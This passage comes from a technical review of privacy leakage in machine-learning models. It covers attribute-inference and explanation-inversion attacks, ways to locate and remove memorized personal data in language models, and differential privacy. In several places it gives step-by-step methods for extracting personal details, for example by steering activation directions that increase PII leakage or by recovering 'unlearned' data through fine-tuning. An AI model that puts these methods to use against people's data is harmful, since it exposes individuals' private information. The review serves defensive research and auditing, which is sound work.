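An attacker can learn almost nothing about anyone from the predictions if the gene has little influence on them, but can learn everyone's gene, whether or not the person was in the training data, if its influence is very large. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* proves more generally that people in the training data face the greatest extra risk when overfitting and the attribute's influence are in balance.

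### Does the attacker need the model at all?

An attacker with records of similar people can train his own model to predict Anna's missing attribute from her other details, without access to the original model. Statisticians call this imputation and have used it since the 1970s to fill gaps in surveys. Jayaraman and Evans tested whether attribute inference does any better.

They trained each neural network on 50,000 records from one of two large datasets. One contained 925,128 patients from 441 Texas hospitals, and the network predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The attacker tried to find Hispanic patients, who were 28% of the total. The other dataset contained about 1.7 million American census records, and the network predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year. The attacker tried to find Asian people, who were 6%. Each time, he knew the other details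 of 10,000 people from the training data and picked the 100 he was most confident belonged to the group.

The table shows the percentage of those 100 who had the attribute. The attacker has some complete records of other people from the same population and uses them for imputation. If he also has the network's predictions or parameters, he trains a small decision tree to combine the two kinds of evidence.

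| Dataset | Attacker's own records | No model | With predictions | With parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| | 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| | 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |
| Census | 5,000 | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| | 500 | 25 | 27 | 85 |
| | 50 | 55 | 60 | 73 |

Access to the network, even to its parameters, did not reliably help an attacker who had 5,000 records of his own. Attackers with fewer records gained a little from the predictions, but usually no more than chance could explain. An attack that used only the predictions inserted "Hispanic" into each record and checked how confident the network became in the patient's real procedure. It was right 28% of the time, the same as picking patients at random. This may be because ethnicity has little influence on which operation a patient needs.

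In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues trained a separate model on the patient records to predict VKORC1 genotype directly, and it was right about five percentage points more often than their attack. Anyone who had those records would not have needed the dosing model. By early 2013, other researchers had proposed dosing formulas in more than 50 papers, so withholding this one would have protected few people.

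### What the parameters add

Access to the parameters helped attackers who had few records. Jayaraman and Evans designed an attack in which the attacker examines the network's neurons, the units that each combine many inputs into one number.

1. The attacker takes the records he has and marks everyone in them as Hispanic, whether they are or not.
2. He runs them through the network and looks for neurons that are more active for the patients who really are Hispanic. Since every record now has the same ethnicity, these neurons must be responding to other details that go with it.
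3. He picks the ten neurons with the strongest link.
4. He marks each of the 10,000 candidates as Hispanic too, and chooses those for whom the ten neurons are most active.

A network trained on 50,000 records learns which details tend to occur together, and its neurons store some of those patterns even if its predictions don't show them. An attacker with 500 hospital records who multiplied the signal from these neurons by his imputed probability was right 62% of the time, as often as an attacker with 5,000 records and no network.

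The gains on the census data are probably exaggerated. Without the network, the attacker did much worse with 500 records (25%) than with 50 (55%). More data can't make the best possible guess worse, since he could ignore the extra records, so the imputation model must have been badly trained. A better one might have closed much of the gap between 25% and 85%.

These results give a network's owner a better reason to withhold its parameters than membership inference did. Membership attacks get most of the information they need from exact probabilities, but here the predictions added little and the parameters could add a lot. Withholding the parameters matters only when the population's patterns aren't already public. If an attacker can download 5,000 similar records, as with the US census, hiding the parameters gives almost no protection.

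A published additive score should reveal less about people's hidden attributes than a published network, although Jayaraman and Evans tested only networks. The score's weights show how each feature relates to the outcome, but it has no neurons that store how the features relate to one another. For example, the 2HELPS2B points give no indication of which patients are likely to be Hispanic.

### Are people in the training data worse off?

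Jayaraman and Evans looked for hospital patients whom imputation with 5,000 records would classify as non-Hispanic, but for whom the network's neurons gave strong evidence of being Hispanic. They found about 76 in each run, of whom about 39 were Hispanic. Publishing the network harms these 39 patients most, so the researchers removed them from the training data and trained the network again. On average, 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 other Hispanic patients became newly exposed. Most of the risk to the removed patients therefore didn't come from their own records. The researchers didn't also retrain the network with those records left in, so it's unclear how many of the changes happened by chance.

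They also compared members with non-members directly, but only for networks trained with differential privacy. Among the hospital patients it picked, the attack on the neurons was right about 49% of those in the training data and 48% of those outside it. On the census data, the figures were 88% and 89%. Differential privacy is designed to make these groups look alike, so the test can't show whether the attack would be more accurate for members if the network were trained without it. The attack still works on networks trained with differential privacy because it relies on patterns that differential privacy leaves in place.

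Models that memorize individual records can reveal more than general patterns. Ronaghi and colleagues trained a language model on doctors' notes. When the prompt contained the details from an appointment reminder, the model revealed far more about the patients in those notes than about similar people outside the training data. It did not when the prompt contained only facts that an acquaintance might know. To learn something personal, an attacker has to make the model retrieve a stored record.

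Someone whose secret an attacker has guessed correctly may not care about this distinction. Jayaraman and Evans cite Graham Cormode, who argued in 2011 that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it lets people make more accurate guesses about an individual, whether or not she was in the data. They agree that the harm is the same, but they want researchers to distinguish the two cases because the remedies differ. Anna can protect herself by refusing to share her record if that record is the source of the risk. If the risk comes from other people's records, only the model's owner can reduce it, by limiting who can use the model or what it discloses. This is also the best argument for keeping some models closed, although doing so protects the whole population, not just the people who supplied the data.

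### Working back from an explanation

Explanations can expose someone more directly. An explanation of a prediction about Anna depends on her own details, so anyone who sees it may be able to work them out.

SHAP assigns each feature a Shapley value, its share of the difference between Anna's prediction and the average one. In a linear model, each feature adds its own amount regardless of the others, so the value is simple:

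Shapley value = weight × (Anna's value − average value)

Suppose a clinic uses a logistic regression in which each year of age adds 0.04 to the log-odds of a stroke, and the average patient is 50. The explanation for one patient, Anna, gives age a Shapley value of 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 0.04 shows that she is 20 years older than average, or 70. If the clinic rounds its explanations to one decimal place, the unrounded value lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and she is between 69 and 71.

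The clinic gains little by keeping the weight and the average secret. An attacker can submit two invented patients, aged 40 and 60, and receive Shapley values of −0.4 and 0.4 for age. The values differ by 0.8 over 20 years, so the weight is 0.04 per year, and they are equal and opposite, so the average age is the midpoint, 50. If the two invented patients differ in every feature, the same two queries reveal every feature's weight and average. The attacker can then work out any patient's features from their explanation, except for features whose weight is zero.

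Points-based scores have the same weakness. Under SCHUFA's published criteria, a score breakdown showing 100 points for payment defaults reveals that the consumer has just settled one. Publishing the criteria isn't dangerous, because they contain nobody's data, but a breakdown of one person's score is about as sensitive as the facts behind it.

In a neural network, the Shapley value for age also depends on Anna's other features, so no simple formula recovers her age from it. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues on commercial explanation services that learns to reverse the explanations instead. The attacker submits his own records, collects their Shapley values, and uses these pairs to train a model that predicts a record from its explanation. He then applies the model to the explanation of someone else's record. A network's complexity therefore gives its users some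 protection that users of a linear model lack, but an attacker can get around it with enough queries.

The attacker still has to obtain the other person's explanation. Oksuz and colleagues mention several ways, including breaking into the place where it is stored, intercepting it, or finding it after the person has shared it online. Limiting queries doesn't prevent this, because he may get the explanation without a query.

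According to Oksuz and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues trained a surrogate to produce explanations for a model that offered none, and those explanations made it easier to reconstruct inputs from the model's predictions.

### Attributes the model never used

A bank might leave sex and race out of its model so that neither can affect its decisions, but Duddu and Boutet showed that the model's explanations can still reveal such attributes. Allana and colleagues, who used Duddu and Boutet's attack to test defenses, describe an attacker who has records of people whose sex he knows and collects the model's explanations for them. He trains a classifier to predict sex from the explanation alone, then applies it to the explanation of someone whose record he hasn't seen. The attack worked without the model's predictions, and also when the sensitive attribute had been left out of the model's training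 data.

This is possible because other features, such as occupation and working hours, can hint at a person's sex. An explanation that reveals something about those features also reveals something about her sex. The software calculates the explanation from the remaining features, so it can't reveal more about her sex than they would. An attacker who already knew those features would learn nothing new about her sex from the explanation, which is consistent with the imputation objection. But an attacker who has only the explanation learns about this particular person, so the objection that he is merely doing science doesn't apply.

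The attack often threatens people who aren't in the training data. Allana and colleagues point out that it threatens the people who use the service, whereas membership inference threatens only those whose records trained the model. A bank customer who receives an explanation may never have been in the bank's training set, so protecting that data doesn't protect her. Even if the clinic trained its stroke model with perfect privacy for its past patients, Anna's Shapley value of 0.8 would still show that she is 70.

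Allana and colleagues tried replacing the training data with synthetic records, training with differential privacy, and adding noise to the explanations. At best, these defenses cut the success of Duddu and Boutet's attack by about half while keeping the model and its explanations useful. Of the three, only adding noise to the explanations directly hides the features of the person receiving the explanation.

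An owner can also make the explanation less precise. If the clinic tells Anna only that her age raised her risk, someone who reads the letter learns that she is over 50 but not that she is 70. The clinic could give the exact numbers only to her doctor, who already knows her age, and store them as carefully as her medical record.

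## Do tools that look inside a model raise or lower leakage?

The last two sections covered explanations of a model's predictions. Interpretability researchers instead study what happens inside the network. They aim to make opaque networks easier to understand, and some use the same tools to find and remove personal details that a language model has memorized. If this works, understanding a network better helps protect the people in its training data. However, anyone who can find those details might also be able to extract them.

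### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron's activation is the number it computes from its inputs. Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with every input. One neuron might output 4 when the text contains a phone number and 0 when it doesn't.

Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a single list of numbers, because most concepts involve many neurons at once. A direction is another list of the same length, which they can add to the activations or subtract from them. If a layer with three neurons outputs (2, 0, 1), adding the direction (0, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, 2), and subtracting it gives (2, −1, 0). *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis behind this, that each high-level concept has its own direction. If so, adding or subtracting that direction should make the concept appear more or less in the model's output.

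Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from them. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as email addresses. Researchers can switch off one feature while leaving the others mostly unchanged.

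### Switching off neurons

In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) were the first to look for "privacy neurons". They trained BERT, a small language model that fills in missing words, on the Enron emails, about half a million messages that became public during an investigation of the energy company.

1. They took a sentence with a private detail, such as a phone number, and hid the detail.
2. They raised each neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and added up how much this increased the model's probability of filling in the hidden detail.
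3. They repeated this for many sentences and picked the neurons that scored highly most often.
4. They fixed the activations of those neurons at zero.

To measure leakage, the researchers ranked all possible phone numbers by the probability the model assigned them. Their exposure score falls by one each time a real number's position in this ranking doubles. Switching off 200 neurons, about 0.5% of those examined, cut average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, which moved a typical number about 60 times further down the ranking. That number was still roughly 300 times nearer the top than in a copy of BERT never trained on the emails. A leakage score for names fell only from 1.21 to 1.15, compared with 0.87 for the copy not trained on the emails.

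The model's predictions on other Enron emails seemed to get only slightly worse, with perplexity rising from 3.07 to 3.11. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and a value of 3 is like choosing among three equally likely words.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, gave every neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches while leaving the model unchanged. The training favored settings that made the model bad at predicting personal details but still good at predicting other text, with as few neurons off as possible. With those neurons off, a version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters correctly predicted 18% of the tokens in Enron personal details, down from 52%, and 63% of the tokens in other text, down from 67%. On a set of court records, removing nearly all the memorized details required switching off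 about 3.5% of neurons, but the model's memory of other text began to suffer at 2%, so some of the neurons that store personal details also help the model recall other text.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) edits the layers that contribute most to each memorized detail, and *PATCH* (2025) edits groups of connected components.

The early results have not held up well on newer models. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, tested DEPN on models they had fine-tuned on records containing names. It still reduced leakage but multiplied the models' perplexity on new text by at least 26. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the factor was as high as 258, which means the model had stopped producing useful text. A model this damaged leaks little anyway, so the fall in leakage is weak evidence that DEPN found the right neurons.

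Shaaban and Elmahallawy suggest that DEPN fails because it examines only the leaking model, so it can't distinguish neurons that store a name from neurons that support the surrounding sentence. Their method adds a comparison.

1. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the real records and another on the same records with invented names or blanks.
2. They select records in which the first copy reveals a hidden name.
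3. They look for neurons that push the first copy's activations away from the second's, and do so more when the real name is present than when a placeholder replaces it.
4. They set the neurons that turn up most often to zero and deploy the first copy.

Switching off 1.6% of neurons in Gemma-2-2B reduced the number of extractable training names from 474 to 59 and slightly improved perplexity on new text. Switching off the same number of neurons at random left 489 names extractable.

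The method did worse on other models. When the smaller Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, the method multiplied its perplexity by 12 to 55. On the two other datasets, switching off random neurons in that model protected names about as well as the method did, with a similar loss of performance. Removing the neurons for names also did little to stop the models from leaking places and organizations.

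Researchers also disagree about where the details are. Wu and colleagues found most privacy neurons in the last three of BERT's twelve layers, while Chen and colleagues found them spread almost evenly through GPT-Neo. In the two largest models that Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested, most were in the first half of the layers for one dataset and in the second half for another.

### Switching off features

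In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to stop language models from revealing email addresses. They first fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama 2 7B on the Enron emails.

1. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations whether a text contained an email address. In Gemma, the ninth layer gave the best results.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on that layer.
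3. They ran 1,538 texts with email addresses through the model and noted which features were most active at the addresses.
4. While the model generated new text, they set the most active of these features to zero. In another version, they shifted the features away from the direction that goes with email addresses.

Researchers asked Gemma for the addresses of 3,300 people, with four differently worded prompts for each. It answered correctly 5.15% of the time, or about 680 times in 13,200. When they switched off 2,000 features, the rate fell to 0.01%, or about one correct answer. Gemma's average accuracy on three question-answering tests fell only from 58.5% to 58.1%.

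Frikha and colleagues conclude that features are better targets than neurons. Switching off 2,000 neurons stopped the leakage as well as switching off 2,000 features did, but it cut accuracy to 55.4%. However, the layer has only 2,304 neurons, so this disabled most of it, while 2,000 features are 3% of the autoencoder's total. When they shifted activations instead of switching anything off, the autoencoder made little difference. One version left 0.03% leakage and 58.1% accuracy without the autoencoder, compared with no leakage and 58.2% accuracy with it.

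The features also respond to email addresses in general, not just memorized ones, so the method may work by making the model worse at writing any address, including one a user needs. The three accuracy tests wouldn't detect this because they cover science and everyday reasoning.

### Editing the weights

The methods described so far need examples of the details to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce memorization without a list of what the model had memorized.

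Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when a particular combination of its weights changes. A general skill, such as grammar, helps with almost every text, so changing the weights behind it raises the loss on nearly all of them. The weights behind one memorized passage matter a lot for that passage but hardly at all for anything else, so their curvature is low when averaged over many texts.

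1. The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through a model and recorded the activations going into certain weight matrices and the gradients of the loss coming back.
2. They used these records to split each matrix into components and ranked the components by average curvature.
3. They kept the top components, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. They did this in only three layers.

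Researchers tested the curvature method on an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They collected passages the model could recite by giving it 64 tokens and checking whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit cut the model's success from 99.9% to 3.4% on these passages, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of famous quotations. A rival method, trained on a list of passages to forget, did about as well on similar passages (6.0%), but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The curvature method also used some known memorized passages, to choose which layers to edit.

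Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model worked out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them to get 220 instead of 260. In the test of factual memory, it recalled common facts, such as a country's largest city, almost as well as before. It did much worse on rarer facts, and its accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%.

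This is a problem for privacy, because a private person's details are rare facts too. An edit that removes whatever only a few texts use can't easily remove Anna's diagnosis and keep the symptoms of a rare disease. When the memorized material is useless, the same edit can improve a model. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its images. The edit cut the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 82% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

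### Can the removed data come back?

All these results measure what a model outputs, but a model can stop producing a detail and still store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested for this by building models in which they knew where the details were stored.

1. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset and divided them into six groups.
2. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on these people's details, mixed with ordinary text. Each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the parameters that the researchers had set aside for this.
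3. They used existing methods to remove the details of people in three of the groups.
4. They checked whether each method had mainly changed the parameters that held those details.

The researchers scored each method by AUC, here the chance that it changed a random parameter that stored the details more than a random one that didn't. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best of three leading methods, scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A simple method that was given information about where to look scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well.

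Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on personal details of other invented people and prompted the models 200 times about each person whose details they had removed. The models reproduced large shares of the removed email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both try to target the places where a model stores facts. SimNPO resisted recovery better, and the informed method resisted it best, though SimNPO matched it on numerical details such as phone numbers.

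The location test may be harder than finding details in an ordinarily trained model, because the researchers scattered each group's details over random parameters, while ordinary training might concentrate them in a few neurons. They also didn't test privacy neurons, sparse autoencoders or the curvature edit. But Merullo and colleagues expect memorized data to resurface if their edited model is trained further, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy warn of the same problem with theirs.

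Other work also suggests that it is hard to remove one memory cleanly. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that in benchmarks by Chang and colleagues, removing the neurons behind one memorized text often affected the model's memory of other texts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes editing the layers where a model looks up a fact, because blocking the fact at a later stage leaves it in the activations, where an attacker might find another way to read it.

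### A direction that works both ways

Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* that the same internal access can raise or lower leakage of personally identifiable information (PII). They fine-tuned three open models on two collections of emails and found activation directions that changed how often the models wrote names, email addresses and phone numbers. They did not use the training data to find these directions.

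The researchers first looked for these directions by comparing the model's activations just before it wrote a personal detail with its activations at other times, but the directions they found had little reliable effect. A numerical search worked better and did not require anyone to understand what the network was doing.

The table shows how many different personal details from the Enron emails appeared in 200,000 texts from each model. In their main experiments, the researchers added or subtracted one direction per layer, but a single direction in the first layer worked about as well in one test.

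| Change | Model | Kind of detail | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction added | Llama 3 8B | Names | 38,411 | 51,810 |
| | Phi-2 | Phone numbers | 2,849 | 3,953 |
| | GPT-Neo | Email addresses | 2,363 | 2,152 |
| Direction subtracted | GPT-Neo | Names | 21,651 | 18,089 |
| | GPT-Neo | Email addresses | 2,428 | 2,174 |

Adding the directions increased the number of details produced in 27 of 36 comparisons, by up to 13,399, and reduced it in the other nine, including the GPT-Neo email addresses in the table. Subtracting them from a different model removed 3,562 names, the largest drop in any test where the model still wrote readable text. That was only 16% of the names, and more than 18,000 remained. Some smaller counts fell by a larger share. On the other email collection, for example, one attack on GPT-Neo found 137 phone numbers before the subtraction and 45 after it. In some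 tests subtraction cut the count to zero, but the model was then writing gibberish.

The name counts probably overstate the leakage, because a model can write a common name without having memorized it. When Marchyok and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo with differential privacy on the other email collection, the model produced none of the phone numbers under the simplest attack but still produced 3,376 of the names, compared with 4,017 without differential privacy.

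The directions may also work more by making the model write more details of a given kind, some of which are real, than by unlocking particular memories. The researchers learned them from model-generated text that mixed real and invented details, and the share of real details made no consistent difference to the results. Still, each attack found some details that no other attack did, between 1% and 13% of those recovered, so adding the directions can reveal leakage that a test with prompts alone would miss.

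### Who can use these tools

All of these tools require access to the model's activations or parameters. Only the developer has this access to a closed model, but anyone can have it for an open-weight model, whose parameters are public.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can search for memorized details and remove or suppress them at any time | Can do the same before release, but can't change copies that people have already downloaded |
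| Attacker | Can only send prompts | Can add directions, undo defenses and train the model further |
| Outside auditor | Can only send prompts, unless the developer grants more access | Can use every internal tool, but often lacks the training data |

This difference determines which defenses are useful. PrivacyScalpel and the subtraction of directions act while a model is running and leave its parameters unchanged. They can protect a closed model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave them out. Zeroed neurons and edited weights remain in the downloaded file, but further training might bring the details back. Shaaban and Elmahallawy therefore assume an owner with full access and an attacker who can only send queries, and they do not study attacks on the parameters. A company that lets customers fine-tune its closed model gives up some of the protection of keeping it closed.

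Unlike making a language model more complicated, closing it thus gives partial protection to the people in its training data. In the test where adding directions helped attackers most, prompts alone produced 38,411 names, about three-quarters as many as prompts and directions together. Attackers can also extract text from closed commercial models, as an earlier section described.

Outside auditors who can only send prompts may miss a few details, and they can't check whether a developer has erased someone's data or only stopped the model from showing it, because the model would reveal nothing in either case. To check, an auditor could train the model further on unrelated personal details and then ask about the person again, as Boglioni and colleagues did.

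Access to the parameters isn't enough, though. If a model produces a name and a phone number, an auditor needs the training data to know whether they belong to a real person. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) explains that most open models don't release their full training data, so research on memorization relies on a few that do. Lee and colleagues describe the same obstacle for methods that trace a model's output to particular training records. An auditor with a hospital's patient records could compare patients inside and outside the training data using only prompts, as Ronaghi and colleagues did with doctors' notes, but an auditor with the parameters and no records could not.

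A hospital can allow a proper audit without publishing either. It could give both to a few auditors under a duty of confidentiality, much as the Court of Justice required companies to show protected material to a regulator or court. The auditors could then run the internal tests, while attackers could still use only prompts. Patients and independent researchers would have to trust the auditors' report, because they couldn't repeat the tests themselves.

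## Can a model be open to inspection and still private?

Patients have to trust the auditors only because the hospital keeps its model closed. A hospital that trains its model with differential privacy can publish every parameter, because random noise added during training limits what anyone can learn from the model about one patient. This limit applies to both a points-based score and a neural network.

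### What differential privacy limits

Take two sets of training records, D and D′, that are identical except that only one of them contains Anna's record. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair, whichever of the two contains the extra record, and for every set S of possible models,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The probabilities come from the random noise in training. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the protection fails. Ly, Ferry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* that δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a method that published one patient's full record, chosen at random, could meet the definition.

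The limit on membership inference follows in three steps.

1. An attacker has some rule for deciding, from the published model, whether Anna was in the training data. Let S be all the models that would lead him to say yes.
2. If her record was in the data, the chance that he says yes is his true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is his false-positive rate.
3. Putting these into the definition gives

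true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table shows what this allows when δ is practically zero. The last two columns show how sure the attacker can become that Anna was in the data, depending on how likely he thought it was beforehand.

| ε | Most members he can identify at a 1% false-positive rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% | 11% |
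| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | No useful limit | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At an ε of 10, the formula multiplies the 1% by about 22,000, so it sets no limit. Swapping D and D′ in the definition does give a limit, but at 99.996% it offers Anna almost no protection. When ε is 5 or less and one candidate in ten is a member, no attack can reach the 95% precision that Jebreel and colleagues require.

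These steps hold however the attacker reaches his decision. He can have all the parameters, the training code, unlimited computing power and everyone else's records, as long as he doesn't know the random noise. The limit also covers anything he computes from the model, which researchers call the post-processing property. Balle and colleagues' network got some accidental protection from its secret random start. Differential privacy also relies on secret randomness, but the owner can calculate its effect.

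The simplest case is a count. Suppose 300 of a clinic's patients had a fever and later a seizure. Adding or removing Anna changes this number by at most 1. The clinic adds random noise and publishes 301.2. If the probability of each amount of noise is proportional to e^(−ε × size of the noise), then any published number is at most e^ε times as likely with Anna as without her. At an ε of 1, the noise averages 1 in size, which hardly matters for a count of 300 but would make it hard to tell whether one patient or none had a rare syndrome.

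### Adding noise to a network and to an additive score

The standard way to train a network privately is to add noise at every training step. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability*.

1. The software takes a random batch of records and calculates each one's gradient, the direction in which that record would push the parameters.
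2. It shortens any gradient above a fixed length, so that no record can push too hard.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise to every parameter's total.
4. It updates the parameters and repeats with a new batch. Each step uses up part of the privacy budget, which is the total ε the owner has decided to allow.

Zhang and Xie (2026) point out in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* that the total noise grows with the size of the network because every parameter gets its own noise. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 1, the total noise has a length of about 5 for a model with 22 parameters, 29 for one with 818 and 1,000 for one with a million. The length of each patient's gradient is capped at the same value in all three models.

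For a logistic regression, the software can add noise just once, either to the finished coefficients or to the total error that it minimizes. It can also add noise while training an explainable boosting machine, an additive score that gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight. The curve for age might be flat until 60 and then rise in steps. Ordinary training adjusts one feature's curve at a time, splitting the feature's range into intervals and changing the curve in each interval to reduce the errors for the patients there.

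*Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) makes this training private. The software picks the intervals at random without using the data, limits how much one patient's error can count, and adds noise to the total error in each interval. Anna has only one age, so on each visit her record affects only one total, and the same privacy budget can cover all the intervals. The noise also changes the average error less in intervals with more patients. Noise of 20 changes it by 0.01 among 2,000 patients, but by 0.8 among 25.

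The private versions lost little accuracy on several classification and regression datasets, even with strong privacy. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that later researchers improved them by removing unimportant features, which leaves more of the privacy budget for the rest.

Noise distorts a model most where there is little data, and in an additive score people can see the distortion. In one example from the 2021 work, noise distorts the predicted risk at age 80. A doctor who notices an implausible jump in the curve can smooth it out, or require that risk never falls with age. These edits don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because they use only the published model and the doctor's own knowledge. Checking the patients' records to decide on an edit would weaken it. The developers of a private neural network can make edits in the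 same way, but they can't see which parameters the noise has distorted.

Newer results suggest that simple models don't always need less noise. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PrivTab, an opaque model with 9.3 million parameters, trained on simulated tables so that its parameters contain nothing about real patients. A hospital runs its records through the model once to produce a short noisy summary, and all later predictions use only that summary. The amount of noise depends on the size of the summary, so the model's millions of parameters don't increase it.

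PrivTab was compared with private logistic regression and a private network on 33 datasets at six privacy levels. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attacker could identify at most 1.1% of the people in the training data under the strictest level and 23% under the loosest. PrivTab was more accurate than both other methods at strict and moderate levels, but the network caught up at loose ones. PrivTab's lead over the network was largest on small datasets, while its lead over logistic regression generally grew with dataset size. This suggests that private logistic regression is a better choice than a private network for small datasets and a worse one for large datasets.

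Without the noise, models of this type leak a lot of information about the records they use. TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2 keep the hospital's records, or data derived from them, in order to make predictions. An attack that used only those predictions was almost always right about the most exposed person in a maternal health dataset. Against PrivTab, the attack's accuracy stayed close to that of guessing. A hospital could publish PrivTab's summary safely, but doctors could not read or correct it.

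### Private rule lists and trees

Rule lists need noise in several places to be private. At each step, the software of Ly and colleagues scores every candidate rule by how well it separates the outcomes, adds noise to the scores, and picks the rule with the best noisy score. It also adds noise to the counts that decide what each rule predicts. Without that second source of noise, a majority vote would break the privacy guarantee, because if patients under a rule split 51 to 50 and one leaves, the prediction could flip. An attacker who knew the other patients' records could then tell whether that patient was in the data.

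The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change a rule's score. That change can be as large as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 when one record is left, but it is at most 0.002 when 1,000 are left. Ly and colleagues found a way to use less noise when many records remain, without the amount of noise itself revealing information about someone in the data.

The experiments used lists of up to five rules. At an ε of 10, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 65.8% on the COMPAS data and from 79.8% to 79.5% on the Adult census records. These losses are small, but always predicting low income would be nearly as accurate on Adult, where 76.1% of people belong to the lower income group. On 1,000 German credit records, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 68.3%. Approving everyone would have been 70% accurate, better than the private list, because 700 of those people had good credit.

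Noise also changed which features the lists relied on. On average, 54% of the seven most important features in the census list matched those in the non-private list at an ε of 1, and 68% did at an ε of 10. Someone who reads a private list to learn what predicts income may therefore be misled.

The researchers' attacks were weak even against ordinary rule lists. By their measure, an attacker could guess membership correctly at most 50.2% to 52.4% of the time on average. The figures for the private lists were about the same or slightly lower, and an ε of 10 guarantees almost no privacy. In this experiment, most of the protection came from the lists being short.

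A private tree can't make separate predictions for very small groups of patients. *Lumberjack* (Lebeda, Erb and colleagues, 2026) builds trees with random questions and keeps a question only if a noisy count shows that enough people reach it. For one tree with up to 100 levels and a δ of one in a million, the lowest cutoff the method can use is 494 people at an ε of 0.1, 58 at 1 and 17 at 4. The paper proves that any private method for deep trees needs such a cutoff. If Anna shares a syndrome with four other patients, the tree can't have a branch for them. This hides her, but it also prevents the tree from learning how the syndrome affects her risk.

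*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) reports that private forests come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones at an ε of 1 or more. But on the Adult dataset, its ordinary models were only 75% to 76% accurate, no better than always predicting low income, so they had little accuracy to lose.

### Mistakes in the accounting

A privacy guarantee covers only the uses of the data that the owner has counted. If a hospital tries twenty settings and publishes the best model, the choice reveals something about the patients, so the hospital must count the search toward the same privacy budget. Alrawajfeh and colleagues set aside half the value of their privacy parameter for choosing one setting in their private logistic regressions and networks. Even the average used to rescale a column of lab results needs noise if the hospital publishes it. Tang, Aydore and colleagues note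 in *Improved Differentially Private Regression via Gradient Boosting* that existing methods for private linear regression depend heavily on a limit for extreme values, which an owner can't set optimally without looking at the data.

The privacy guarantee also depends on whether ε is set per recording or per patient. Some patients in the data used to train 2HELPS2B had more than one recording. If the hospital sets ε to 1 per recording, the guarantee for a patient with three recordings has an ε of 3.

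Experts also make mistakes, and Lebeda and colleagues found privacy errors in more than ten papers on private random forests. Outsiders can find such errors only if the owner publishes the training method, so secrecy can leave patients less safe. Alrawajfeh and colleagues used Lean, a computer proof checker, to verify the main steps of their privacy proof. They tested the software separately because a correct proof doesn't rule out a bug in the code.

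### Defending LORIS

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues tested several defenses against their attack on LORIS, the cancer model whose training cohort they had identified. The table shows how often the attack was right about whether a cohort was in the training data, and how well each model predicted which patients in the main cohort of 964 would respond to treatment. A score of 0.5 on either measure is no better than guessing.

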